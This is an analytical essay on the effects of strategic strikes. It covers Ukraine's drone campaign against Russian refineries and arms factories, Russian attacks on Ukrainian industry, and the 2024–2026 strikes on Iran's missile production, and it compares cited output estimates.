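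All of a refinery's crude has to go through a distillation column, and most refineries have only a few. *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* (Aris, 2026) reports that a drone attack in late July 2026 shut down one distillation unit at Lukoil's refinery in Perm, and with it about a third of the plant's capacity. A storage tank is usually one of dozens, so if it burns, the owner loses the oil inside and uses another.

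Sergey Vakulenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, who was head of strategy at the oil company Gazprom Neft until February 2022, has written much of the best analysis of the campaign. His *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (2026) describes how Ukraine concentrated on storage tanks at oil ports that spring. Two weeks of strikes on the Baltic port of Ust-Luga hit 16 of its 54 tanks, severely damaging five, and stopped shipments for a fortnight. In the worst two weeks, the number of loaded tankers leaving Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports halved. But in the second half of April, Russia exported 3.8 million barrels of crude a day by sea, about 500,000 more than its average for the previous three years.

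When a Russian refinery loses a distillation column, its fuel output usually falls by a smaller percentage than its distillation capacity, because Russian refineries tend to have more distillation capacity than their secondary units can use. If a refinery lost one of two identical columns, its gasoline output would probably fall by 30 percent rather than 50, according to Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*.

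### 2025: 38 percent of capacity, 9 percent of output

In 2024 Ukraine could regularly attack only refineries near the border, such as those at Krasnodar and Rostov. Most damaged plants kept running at least in part and returned to full output within weeks. The attacks cost the industry money but did not present "a major problem", as Vakulenko (2025) put it.

A much larger campaign began on 2 August 2025. Over two months, drones hit 16 refineries with a combined capacity of 123 million tonnes of crude a year, out of Russia's total of 327 million. At the lowest point, Russian refineries processed about 4.85 million barrels a day, 9 percent less than the 5.3 million they processed in July. Some news outlets reported that Russia had lost 38 percent of its refining capacity, a figure that counts the full capacity of every refinery hit. The Wall Street Journal put the loss at 13 to 17 percent,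 according to bne IntelliNews' *Can Russia weather Ukrainian drone attack fuel crisis?*.

These figures differ because they measure different things. The 38 percent figure includes the full capacity of every refinery that drones hit, even if they damaged only one unit and crews soon repaired it. For example, drones hit the Volgograd refinery on 13 and 14 August, and it was fully working again by 25 August.

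Russia also had idle refining capacity before the attacks. It refines at most 270 million tonnes a year, which leaves at least 17 percent of its capacity unused, including some old equipment that nobody has decommissioned. (Vakulenko gives 22 percent, but that doesn't match his own totals.) Other plants could therefore take over some of the damaged plants' work.

The throughput figures limit how much capacity the drones could have disabled. Russia's nominal capacity was 6.5 million barrels a day, of which 18 percent was idle in July and 25 percent at the low point in August and September. By then the drones had disabled 7 percent of capacity if no idle plant took over any work, or 25 percent if every undamaged plant was running at full capacity. The Wall Street Journal's estimate lies between these limits and is plausible. The effect over the whole year was smaller, since a 9 percent loss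 lasting from August to December would have reduced the annual total by less than 4 percent.

Even this modest loss left drivers in some regions short of gasoline. Russia used only about 120 million tonnes of oil products a year at home and exported the rest, so for most fuels it could cut exports first. It made almost twice as much diesel as it needed but only 16 percent more gasoline, and a 10 percent fall in gasoline output used up most of that margin.

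### From spring to November 2026

After a pause in January and two months in which Ukraine attacked mainly ports or nothing at all, Russian refineries were again processing 5.2 million barrels a day by late March 2026. In April and May, Ukraine attacked refineries 26 times, as often as in August and September 2025, but throughput fell by up to 700,000 barrels a day, compared with 480,000 in the earlier period. Construction work at the large TANECO refinery also contributed to the fall. The oil company Tatneft had brought that work forward, probably to avoid losing production at the summer peak.

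In June, Ukrainian drones got through the air defences around Moscow and hit both of the main units at the city's refinery within a week. Russian refineries processed 3.8 million barrels a day that month, 30 percent less than a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in EconoTimes' *Russian Refining Falls to a 20-Year Low* (2026). Throughput fell to 3.6 million barrels a day in July, the lowest since May 2002, according to EA Analytics estimates reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refining Falls to 24-Year Low After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2026).

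| Period | What Ukraine attacked | Crude processed, million barrels a day | Change from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | 16 refineries, 38% of capacity | 4.85 | −9% |
| Late March 2026 | Mostly oil ports | 5.2 | −2% |
| April–May 2026 | Refineries, 26 times | 4.5 | −15% |
| July 2026 | 18 refineries | 3.6 | −32% |
| End of October 2026 | Few refineries for two weeks | 5.0 | −6% |
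| November 2026 | 17 refineries, over 60% of capacity | 3.2 | −40% |

The figures come from several analysts who use different methods, so small differences between rows mean little. The last two figures come from Kpler, a firm that tracks oil shipments.

President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October. Neither government acknowledged it, and attacks continued, but Ukraine's strikes eased for about two weeks. *Hitting diesel* (Voloshin, 2026) cites Kpler's estimates that refinery output rose from 3.8 million barrels a day in the summer to about 5 million by the end of October. Refineries regained most of their lost output as soon as crews had time to make repairs. This recovery is the best evidence that the strikes had done little permanent damage, much as bombing left most of Leuna's capacity in Germany intact.

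The attacks resumed in the last days of October and soon came almost daily. By 18 November they had disrupted or stopped 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries, according to two industry sources cited in *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. The sources estimated that processing had fallen from over 700,000 tonnes a day to about 400,000 tonnes (roughly 3 million barrels), against a capacity of 930,000 tonnes.

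That drop of about 45 percent compares the low point with the high point just after the pause. The sources also said that the November average up to that date was still above 500,000 tonnes a day, only 5 to 10 percent below September and October. The attacks continued, and Kpler's average for the whole of November was 3.2 million barrels a day, down from 4.2 million in October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*. Kpler's analyst said Russia had last refined so little in 1998 or 1999. The latest monthly estimates, from the first days of December, end with November.

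The capacity of the refineries attacked was a poor guide to lost output in 2025 but a much better one by November 2026. In 2025 the attacked plants would normally have processed about 2 million barrels a day, assuming they ran at the national average rate. National output fell by 480,000 barrels a day, so these plants lost about a quarter of their output. In mid-November 2026 the plants hit since late October had a capacity of about 500,000 tonnes a day and would otherwise have been processing about 375,000. National output fell by 300,000 tonnes a day, or four-fifths of what they would have processed. The mid-November figure exaggerates the change because it is a low point, but Kpler's average for the whole month still gives a loss of nearly 60 percent.

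### What changed in 2026

The main change was the number of drones. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that production and procurement of long-range strike drones had tripled during the year (Stanovych, 2026, *Ukraine says its strikes have knocked out more than 51% of Russia's oil refining capacity*). One manufacturer, Firepoint, was making about 100 a day, and roughly a tenth of them reached their targets, according to CEPA's *Running on Empty*. *Running on empty* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that Ukraine launched about 350 long-range drones a day in the first half of August, by some estimates, and hit at least 43 facilities, which is more than 100 drones for each facility. Ukraine can sustain such losses only because the drones are cheap and it can keep making them.

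The drones also flew farther, and in July they reached Omsk, Russia's largest refinery, more than 2,500 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Payloads had already grown by 2025, and Vakulenko thinks damage per attack rose again in 2026. The greater range also helped drones get through, because Russia had far more places to defend. Ukraine can send drones to a poorly protected refinery much more easily than Russia can move air defences there. Refineries have put nets and improvised covers over vulnerable equipment, but these did not prevent the losses of 2026.

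Ukraine also returned to the same plants more often. By August it had attacked the Yaroslavl refinery six times that year, and in November the Volgograd refinery stopped for the fourth time in 2026. Drones struck the Perm refinery on 25 September, as crews were about to finish repairs from an August attack. A newly restarted plant is an excellent target because the attacker destroys both its future output and the repair work.

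Finally, Ukraine aimed at equipment that is harder to replace. Ukrainian planners told the Financial Times that they were now targeting primary refining units, catalyst units and compressors. *We don't need to hit the entire plant* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Washington Post examined 54 strikes and found that more than half appeared to have damaged primary units. Drones also damaged more of the complex secondary units, some of which need imported parts.

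Sources disagree about how much sanctions on parts have lengthened repairs. The analyst George Voloshin argues that they have left repair crews unable to keep up. A strike in August damaged critical equipment at Orsk that was apparently imported, and the worst-case estimate for repairs was six months. Reuters' sources expected the Moscow refinery to stay shut for at least six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026).

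In *Gasoline Crisis*, an interview with the journalist Albats (2026), Vakulenko doubted this, because other refineries had usually restarted within two or three weeks, even after repeated strikes. He suggested that the owners might prefer to keep the Moscow plant shut to avoid attracting more drones. But he did see why it might take longer to repair than most. When the owners modernised it in 2020, they replaced many separate units with two compact ones. This made sense in peacetime, but it concentrated the equipment instead of dispersing it, so a single hit now damages several stages of the process.

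The figures mostly support Vakulenko. Strikes put at least 26 refineries out of operation between January and July, by S&P Global's count, but only seven were still down at the end of August. The October recovery also supports him. Some plants clearly took much longer to repair, but the number of attacks probably did more than slower repair to reduce output. As the repair-race formula implies, once Ukraine could attack often enough, it could reduce output even if repairs were quick. Vakulenko told Albats that in 2025 crews had repaired damage about as fast as drones caused it, but that by June 2026 they could no longer keep up.

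### Claims and estimates

On 5 October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said its strikes had knocked out more than 51 percent of Russia's refining capacity. Kpler's average for that month implies that about 35 percent of capacity was idle, and roughly half of that had been idle before the 2025 campaign. The ministry may have counted the full capacity of every plant it had hit, as the news reports did in 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed that refining output had fallen 55.4 percent since January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing*. If January's level was near the 5.2 million barrels a day of late March, a fall of that size would leave 2.3 million, well below even the November low in Reuters' report.

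Independent commentators disagreed almost as widely, as Meduza's *Is Russia's fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026) shows. In August Vakulenko estimated that refining had fallen by 25 to 28 percent. The economic commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev called this "nonsense" and said it had fallen by 65 to 70 percent. Vakulenko replied that if gasoline output had fallen as far as Shiryaev claimed, none would be reaching ordinary Russians. Vakulenko was much closer. Kpler's summer average was 28 percent below the July 2025 level, though the July 2026 estimate suggests that the drop in the worst month was somewhat larger than his range.

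In late September the Russian government classified the last public data on refinery throughput and output, which made estimates harder to check. The state statistics agency still reported that output of petroleum products and coke in September was 17 percent lower than a year earlier. Output in September 2025 was already 9 percent below its July 2025 level, so the two declines together put output about 24 percent below July 2025. That is close to what Reuters' sources implied for September.

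### Queues, imports and revenue

Vakulenko estimates that Russia's gasoline output fell from 3.5 million tonnes in March 2026 to between 2.25 and 2.65 million in July. A CNN team found that almost all of the country's regions had shortages or disrupted supplies in early July, and that many filling stations rationed sales (Sebastian, Ullah and colleagues, 2026, *Almost every Russian region hit by fuel crisis*). President Putin described the problem as "certain inconveniences".

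The shortage spread far beyond the plants that drones had hit. Drivers in Irkutsk, in eastern Siberia, could not refuel even though there is a very large refinery nearby. Vakulenko guessed that the oil company Rosneft was sending Siberian fuel west to replace what its damaged plants on the Volga could no longer make. He thought national gasoline supply in June was only 10 to 15 percent below normal consumption. People keep driving even when fuel is scarce, so a small shortfall soon produces long queues.

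Government policy made the queues longer. The state pays refiners a subsidy that keeps gasoline up to 30 roubles a litre below its market value, which encourages people to use more. Only Russian companies receive the subsidy, so a Belarusian refinery selling its own fuel in Russia can't compete on price. Fuel subsidies cost about 2.6 trillion roubles in 2025, or half the federal budget deficit, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Fuel Shortages Are Manageable but the Kremlin’s Options Are Shrinking* (2026).

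Russia banned gasoline exports until the end of January 2027, restricted diesel exports and bought fuel abroad. Belarus sent 141,000 tonnes of gasoline in the first 25 days of June, compared with about 1,000 tonnes a year earlier, and India sent at least 60,000 tonnes. But neighbours cannot replace Russia's refineries. Belarus refines 14 or 15 million tonnes of crude a year and could refine 20 million at most, whereas Russia normally refines about 270 million.

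Gasoline output recovered to 3.4 million tonnes in October, close to March's level. It then fell to 2.5 million in November, about 20 percent short of demand, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). Russia imported 370,000 tonnes of fuel by sea that month and another 130,000 from Belarus. Ship-tracking data suggest that over two-fifths of the seaborne fuel was diesel, so imported gasoline covered only a little over half of the 600,000-tonne gap.

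An app that collects drivers' reports showed the share of stations with gasoline falling from 90 percent on 10 November to 49 percent on 29 November. Drivers are probably more likely to report when they can't find fuel, and Vakulenko has warned against drawing national conclusions from a similar service. Still, such a steep fall within three weeks is hard to explain unless supplies had worsened.

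The strikes on refineries have hurt drivers more than the state's revenue. When Russia can't refine a barrel of oil, it can still export it as crude and lose only the value that refining would have added. This happened in April, when crude exports rose as refining fell. Oil prices were also high because of the war in Iran. In August, the Center for the National Interest's *Russia's Pain at the Pump* described the Kremlin's oil revenues as "largely insulated". They were probably less secure by November, because Ukraine was also attacking ports and Reuters reported that the damage was limiting exports.

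### Did the army run short?

The loss of its synthetic fuel plants grounded the German air force in the Second World War. Ukrainian strikes have had no similar effect on the Russian army, and there is little evidence that it has run short of fuel at all.

The clearest reports of fuel shortages among Russian troops come from July 2026. Soldiers described fuel rationing, disrupted supply and, in some units, walking for miles to fetch provisions, while volunteer groups asked the public to donate gasoline (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russian Troops Face Fuel Rationing After Ukraine's Refinery Strikes*). The soldiers' accounts appeared in a Ukrainian newspaper and don't show how many units were affected or for how long. Shortages in Crimea are no better evidence of the refinery strikes' effect, because Ukraine was also attacking the roads, railways and ships that carry fuel there.

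The army will probably be among the last to run short of fuel. Vakulenko told Albats that the war used "very little" fuel because the front hardly moved. Tanks and heavy lorries burn diesel, of which Russia had a far larger surplus than of any other fuel, and the state holds separate reserves for the army. Soldiers have reported lacking gasoline, which is used mainly in cars, vans, motorcycles and small generators. Losing it makes life at the front harder and more dangerous, but armoured vehicles can still operate.

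The diesel surplus is shrinking, though. Russia made about 240,000 tonnes a day in March 2026 and nearly 180,000 in late October. For most of November, output was more than 35 percent below the same period of 2023. If the 2023 level was near the 230,000 tonnes a day of 2025, Russia was making just under 150,000. Domestic consumption is between 126,000 and 148,000 tonnes a day, according to Voloshin's figures, so the surplus had almost disappeared. Winter demand is also harder to meet, because Russia makes little diesel that still flows at −30°C. A few more months like November could force the government to choose between supplying the army and supplying freight or farming. It would almost certainly choose the army, as Germany chose munitions over fertiliser.

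The evidence of an effect on arms plants is weaker still. None of these reports identifies a factory that stopped work for lack of fuel. Russian factories run mostly on electricity and natural gas, and Russia makes most of its electricity from gas, nuclear power and hydropower, so refinery strikes would affect them mainly by delaying deliveries. By the end of November 2026, the campaign had caused a large, measurable loss of fuel, but no drop in weapons production had been measured.

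## What have strikes done to arms factories in Russia and Ukraine?

Ukraine attacks Russia's arms factories much less often than its oil industry. Re:Russia's *The Second Theatre of War* (2026), an analysis based on reports by two Ukrainian news agencies, counts 157 successful strikes on oil facilities and 55 on other industry in 2025. For the first five months of 2026, it counts 68 on oil facilities and 18 on other industry.

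| Type of plant | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 15 | 3 |
| Explosives and ammunition | 9 | 3 |
| Missiles | 8 | in "other" |
| Fertiliser | in "other" | 4 |
| Aircraft | in "other" | 3 |
| Other | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 18 |

In Re:Russia's count, the monthly rate fell from 4.6 strikes to 3.6, but it has probably risen a good deal since. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in October* (2026), which uses a Ukrainian news site's map of verified strikes, lists nine hits on the defence industry and six on chemical plants that month. Some of this increase may come from the different counting methods, because Re:Russia leaves out strikes on minor targets. But according to the UK Defence Journal (2026), British Defence Intelligence judged in August that Ukraine had "highly likely" made more and deeper strikes on military industry in the previous six months than in any earlier period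 of the war.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *New analysis reveals scale of Ukrainian attacks on Russian industrial capacity* (2026) gives a far larger total of around 3,400 strikes. It goes back to 2022, draws on more than 700 Telegram channels and defines industry very broadly. About 1,000 of the strikes hit power lines, substations and power plants, another 700 hit oil and gas facilities, and some hit farms near the border. The total counts every strike equally, whether it cuts a rural power line or wrecks a chip factory. Re:Russia's count is the better guide to attacks on arms production, although neither count measures lost output.

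### A chip factory in Bryansk

The Kremniy El works in Bryansk made chips for Iskander ballistic missiles, Kalibr cruise missiles and several air defence systems. It was the Russian Defence Ministry's second-largest supplier of microelectronics, according to *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory* (Tsybulska, 2026). Six drone attacks had not critically damaged it. On 10 March 2026 Ukrainian aircraft fired Storm Shadow cruise missiles at it, and at least five hit the main production building. Russian officials reported seven people killed and 42 wounded.

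The fire covered about 1,400 square metres. Charter 97's *Defense Express* (2026) puts the main hall at roughly 140 by 140 metres, so about 7 percent of the floor burned. A tank factory might recover quickly from a fire that size, but chip production needs almost dust-free air, so smoke and shock can ruin equipment that the fire never reached. Some of the plant's machines were Soviet models whose makers no longer exist, and sanctions make replacements hard to buy.

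Ukraine's General Staff expected the attack on the Kremniy El plant in Bryansk to stop production for about six months, according to OSW's *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026). The trade publication Defense Express thought that even a partial recovery would take years. Partisans who said they had scouted the site reported hurried repairs, according to UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk* (2026). Ukraine attacked the plant again on 7 July, and Channel 24's *Горит ВПК России* (2026) reported that the General Staff was still assessing the damage. The second attack, four months after the first, suggests that Ukrainian planners did not think the plant was permanently out of action.

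There are no public figures for the plant's output since March. Even if it made nothing, the loss would affect missile factories only slowly, because they hold stocks of components, Russia smuggles in foreign chips, and the Mikron factory near Moscow can make some of the plant's products. German arms makers survived the loss of ball bearings in much the same way, though a chip designed for one guidance system is probably harder to replace than a bearing.

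### The Votkinsk missile plant

The plant at Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, is an even more important target because it makes Yars and Bulava intercontinental missiles, as well as the ballistic missiles for the Iskander-M and Kinzhal systems. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Since the start of the year, Ukraine’s Defense Forces have struck three* (2026) that Flamingo cruise missiles destroyed the plant's workshop No. 22 on the night of 21 February.

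No reliable estimate has emerged of how long the strike stopped work in the workshop, or whether it stopped work elsewhere. Production could have halted if every missile passed through the workshop and the plant had no second line for that step, but the loss could be small if the workshop handled only one product or if another workshop could do the same work. Russia continued to fire ballistic missiles after the strike, but it could have built them earlier.

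### Nitric acid at Novomoskovsk

The Azot chemical works at Novomoskovsk makes fertiliser and nitric acid, which explosives makers need. Ukrainian drones hit it on 14 and 26 June 2026. British analysts found in satellite images that the first attack had destroyed a storage building and cooling equipment. By 30 June a pipeline was also wrecked, the coolers were still damaged, and the transformer yard of a neighbouring power plant had been hit. The analysts judged it "highly likely" that the attacks had disrupted production, but did not estimate the capacity lost or the repair time.

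This plant is closer to being a bottleneck than most. *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*, by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, names only two plants that supply the explosives industry with large amounts of concentrated nitric acid, at Novomoskovsk and Berezniki. Berezniki is also the only source of an acid mixture used to make propellant. The service expected any major disruption at these plants to cause serious interruptions throughout ammunition production.

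That forecast may underestimate the government's ability to ration nitrogen. Both owners also make fertiliser, so Russia could take nitrogen from farmers to supply its shell factories, as Germany did in 1944. This would help only while the equipment that concentrates the acid still worked. No figures for shell output after June are available to test the forecast.

### Output under attack

Russia made about 7 million artillery shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, by the Estonian estimate, more than 17 times its 2021 output. About half the 2025 total was howitzer shells and a third was mortar rounds.

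The multiple exaggerates Russia's growth because demand was low and factories were idle in 2021. Speer's armaments index exaggerated growth for a similar reason. Most of Russia's early growth came from restarting idle capacity, and later growth came from new investment. Still, 7 million rounds a year is about 19,000 a day, and Russian forces have generally fired 10,000 to 15,000 a day since mid-2022. Russia could have lost a fifth of its production and still made enough to fire 15,000 a day. It has also imported 5 to 7 million rounds since 2023 from Iran and North Korea, where Ukraine can't attack the factories.

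Current production figures for missiles and attack drones are harder to find, so the number fired is a rough substitute. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that Russia fired over eight times as many ballistic missiles at Ukraine in 2025 as in 2023. CSIS infers that production capacity rose by as much. The firing figures don't establish that, since a state can also fire missiles from stock or buy them abroad, but an increase this large would be hard to sustain for long without much higher production.

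Russia had fired 167 ballistic missiles in 2026 when CSIS wrote, some time after NATO's July summit. CSIS expected as many as 840 for the whole year because Russia usually fires more towards the end of the year. To reach 840, Russia would have had to fire more than four times as fast for the rest of the year.

Russia launched 1,235 drones in one week of March 2026, including 740 attack drones, according to Ukrainian figures cited by OSW. At that rate it would use about 38,000 attack drones a year, though the week included one very large raid and may not be typical. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones vs Russian defence industrial base* reports that Ukraine planned to make about 30,000 attack drones in 2025 and that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia planned to make at least twice as many.

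None of these figures measures the effect of the strikes, because nobody knows how much Russia would have produced without them. The shell total also predates the heavier attacks of 2026. The slow rate of missile launches in early 2026 could reflect lost production at Votkinsk or a decision to save missiles for the winter.

A better test would compare weapons that depend on a damaged plant with similar weapons that don't. If Iskander production fell for months after the Votkinsk strike while cruise missile production held steady, the strike would be the likely cause. This comparison requires production figures that Russia keeps secret.

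Here too, the number of plants shut at any time depends on how often Ukraine hits them and how long each stays shut. If each of the nine defence-industry hits in October had closed a different plant, and Ukraine kept up that rate, six-month stoppages would leave 54 plants shut at any time, while two-week stoppages would leave only four or five. For most of the plants Ukraine has hit, nobody outside Russia knows whether the stoppage was closer to two weeks or six months.

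### Why large factories survive small warheads

Ukraine's Liutyi drone now carries a warhead of up to 75 kg, up from 50 kg. A warhead that size can do serious damage at a refinery, where equipment stands in the open and a broken pipe may shut down everything connected to it. But an arms factory's machines are indoors, often in separate buildings that can operate independently.

According to Ukrainska Pravda, the main assembly lines at Uralvagonzavod, the tank factory in Nizhny Tagil, lie behind rings of less important buildings, with concrete firewalls between sections. The factory has at least two boiler houses and three parallel pipelines, so losing one need not stop production. It is also about 1,700 km from the border. A drone that reaches the factory and burns part of a roof may leave the heavy machine tools underneath needing little more than cleaning. American bombers had the same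 problem with German aircraft plants in 1944.

Heavier warheads do more damage, but not in proportion to their weight. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive charge, so a charge six times as large reaches only about 1.8 times as far. The Storm Shadow's greater advantage is that it breaks into a building before its main charge explodes. Ukraine has few such missiles. Re:Russia identified six verified attacks with Storm Shadow or its French version in the first five months of 2026, and cites another analyst's count of nine with the Flamingo.

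Russian factories have added their own defences. Several have air defence systems on towers or mounds beside them, and some hang nets around important buildings. The nets have become less effective as drones have improved, and attackers can use them to identify which workshops matter. In July 2025 a drone hit the netted Energia battery plant in Yelets. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Forces Strike Russian Energia Plant That Makes Batteries for Iskander Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukraine attacked the same plant with missiles in October 2026, so the first strike had evidently not closed it permanently.

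### The move to chemicals and components

Diplomacy caused the first shift in targets, from energy to the defence industry. Ukrainska Pravda counted seven successful drone strikes on the defence industry and 24 on energy in the 11 weeks before a truce on energy strikes took hold in spring 2025. In the following 15 weeks it counted 19 on the defence industry and none on energy. The targets in those 15 weeks already included makers of explosives, electronics and optical fibre.

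In 2026 Ukraine increasingly attacked chemical plants and specialised suppliers. Chemical plants share some of a refinery's weaknesses, and specialised suppliers are attractive targets because there are so few of them. In October Ukraine attacked the AVISMA works, which makes 96 percent of Russia's titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Strikes AVISMA Plant, Which Produces 96% of Russia’s Titanium Sponge* (2026). In November it attacked ANOZIT, which UNN's *The Ukrainian Armed Forces struck Russia’s only manufacturer of a key component* (2026) describes as Russia's only maker of ammonium perchlorate for rocket propellant.

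Ukraine also has an urgent reason to stop ballistic missiles before Russia can launch them. According to CSIS, Ukraine has intercepted only 10.2 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at it in 2026, compared with over 85 percent of long-range attack drones in many raids.

The new targets are better chosen than assembly halls, but Russia may be able to replace a plant's output even if that plant is the only domestic producer. China is the world's largest producer of titanium sponge and could sell some to Russia. Missile makers may hold months of propellant or finished motors. Russian industry used to make gunpowder almost entirely from imported Central Asian cotton, and Estonian intelligence believes it has learned to make some from wood and flax. The case for these strikes depends on Russia's stocks and substitutes, and Allied planners misjudged Germany's when they bombed Schweinfurt.

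### Ukraine's industry under Russian attack

Russia has bombed Ukraine's arms plants and power grid since 2022, with many more missiles than Ukraine has been able to use. On 14 March 2026 it launched 430 drones and 68 missiles in a single attack. OSW reports that the attack damaged a large power station and a major substation near Kyiv, and cut electricity, heating and gas. Ukraine said it had stopped 402 of the drones and 58 of the missiles.

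Ukraine's production of long-range weapons has nevertheless grown very fast. Ukraine used six times as many long-range drones in 2025 as in 2024, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). It planned for about 82 attack drones a day in 2025, and by August 2026 it was launching about 350 a day.

The council puts production capacity for long-range weapons at about $25 billion a year. Actual output is probably far lower. 350 drones a day would cost about $7 billion a year at $55,000 each, a commonly quoted price for Ukraine's FP-1 drone. Ukrainian manufacturers have often said they could make more weapons than the government can afford to buy.

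A lack of money therefore seems to have limited Ukraine's arms output more than Russian bombing has, and foreign money probably explains much of the growth. Western aid covers a large part of the state's civilian spending, which frees tax revenue for the army. Some governments also pay Ukrainian factories directly, as Denmark first did in 2024.

Dispersal has probably kept Russia from stopping the growth in Ukraine's arms output, though it can't itself make output grow. Drone assembly suits small workshops because it needs few heavy machines and little electricity, which a generator can supply during a power cut. Larger sites remain vulnerable. In October 2026 a cardboard and paper mill in Kyiv said that an attack had badly damaged its main production facilities and stopped its work, according to the Russian state media report *Предприятие в Киеве, собиравшее ракеты "Фламинго", остановило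 работу* (Ilyukhin, 2026). Russia's defence ministry had linked the mill to production of the Flamingo missile. The mill's statement confirms the stoppage but not the link, and it gives no measure of lost missile production.

Much of the supply chain for Ukrainian drones is safe from Russian strikes because many of the motors, batteries and electronics come from China, and Russia will not bomb Chinese factories. North Vietnam had the same advantage when it imported its weapons. But relying on China leaves Ukraine vulnerable to Chinese export controls, which could do more damage to its drone production than a missile attack on any one workshop.

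Growth in arms output doesn't prove that the bombing was harmless in either Ukraine or Russia. In Ukraine, power cuts, air-raid alarms and the cost of moving workshops must all have reduced production. But Ukraine's record suggests that heavier missiles would not by themselves have let Russia stop it from making drones. Such missiles work best against a plant like Kremniy El, where a few rooms hold equipment that is very hard to replace.

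## What did the campaign against Iran's missile industry achieve?

Ukrainian and Russian weapons have to get past working air defences to hit a factory. In the spring of 2026, American and Israeli aircraft over Iran met much less resistance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate in *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026) that American forces had knocked out 82 percent of Iran's air defence missile systems. Iran's air force, which used to fly 30 to 100 sorties a day, now flew none.

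The campaign against Iran is the closest modern case to a pure test of attacking an industrial base, because two technically superior air forces controlled the sky over a much weaker state and set out to destroy its arms industry. They probably cut Iran's missile production by about half. By November 2026, seven months after they stopped bombing the factories, Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month.

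### Three rounds of strikes

Israel struck about 20 critical targets in Iran's missile and arms industry in October 2024 and about 100 in the 12-day war of June 2025. In the war of 28 February to 8 April 2026, Israel and the United States struck more than 2,600 missile and industrial targets, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

| Round | Targets struck | Expected setback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
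| October 2024 | About 20 | A year or more | Production back to full speed by early 2025 |
| June 2025 | About 100 | Several years | Arsenal grew from 1,300 to 2,500 missiles by February 2026 |
| February–April 2026 | Over 2,600 | Years | Up to 50 missiles a month by November 2026 |

After each round, the Israeli military concluded that it needed to hit more targets. It seems to have paid less attention to the possibility that Iran would rebuild its missile plants first and leave much of the other damage unrepaired.

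Iran's arsenal grew by an average of about 150 missiles a month after June 2025, 50% more than the 100 a month that Secretary of State Rubio later cited. Some of the increase may have come from repaired missiles, finished parts or revised estimates, but the June 2025 strikes had clearly not halted production for years. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* (2026) reports Cooper's testimony that Iran's ability and intent to build more missiles rose in November and December 2025. He said this helped shape the aims of the 2026 war.

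Israel's figure of 2,600 includes missile targets as well as industrial ones. Its count of about 30,000 American and Israeli attacks in the 2026 war includes attacks of every kind. The industrial share of that total could be small. By Cooper's count, about 1,450 of more than 13,500 American strikes, or 11 percent, hit weapons factories.

In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (2026), Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at King's College London, finds that the three rounds of strikes targeted more than 40 ballistic missile sites, almost 20 cruise missile sites and more than 20 drone sites, plus dozens of supporting sites. His numbers are much lower than counts of individual targets because a site may contain many buildings, each a separate target.

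### Propellant mixers

Iran increasingly relies on solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch within minutes. To make a solid-fuel motor, workers mix powdered fuel and oxidiser with a binder, pour the slurry into a casing, and heat it in a concrete pit for days until it sets. The mixing requires planetary mixers, large machines whose blades revolve around a central point.

Israel treated these mixers as the bottleneck. In 2024 and 2025 it concentrated its strikes on the buildings that housed them, and in June 2025 it also struck factories that could probably make new ones. By September 2025 Iran was repairing mixing buildings at Parchin and Shahroud, but it probably still lacked the mixers, according to Gambrell (2025, *AP report*). Experts thought Iran could buy them from China.

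The strikes left most of the remaining equipment intact. Carl Parkin, then a fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimated Iran's capacity by counting casting pits in satellite images. Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, uses a simple formula:

Motors per month = casting pits × (31 ÷ days each motor takes to set)

If each of its 44 pits took 10 days per motor, Iran could make 136 motors a month. The top of Parkin's preferred range is 217. About 70 percent of the pits were at Shahroud, the newest and largest plant, which the June 2025 strikes left largely untouched. If Iran could replace the mixers quickly, it could return to high output without rebuilding much else. Parkin also raised the possibility that mixing had never been the bottleneck, in which case Iran could recover even sooner.

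The arsenal's growth suggests that Iran replaced the mixers or worked around their loss within months, though how it did so is not publicly known. Israel seems to have overestimated how hard this would be, much as the Allies did when they bombed Germany's ball bearing factories.

In 2026 the attackers struck many more stages of production. Lamson lists sites for guidance, propulsion, warheads, airframes, launchers and final assembly, as well as universities that supported missile design. The attackers also struck civilian industries that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium. This was a better plan, because new mixers are of little use to a factory that has no guidance units or motor casings. It also covered liquid-fuel missiles. Kasapoğlu points out in *Between Attrition and Adaptation* that these need engines, pumps and valves from a separate supply chain. Destroying every mixer would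 therefore not stop their production.

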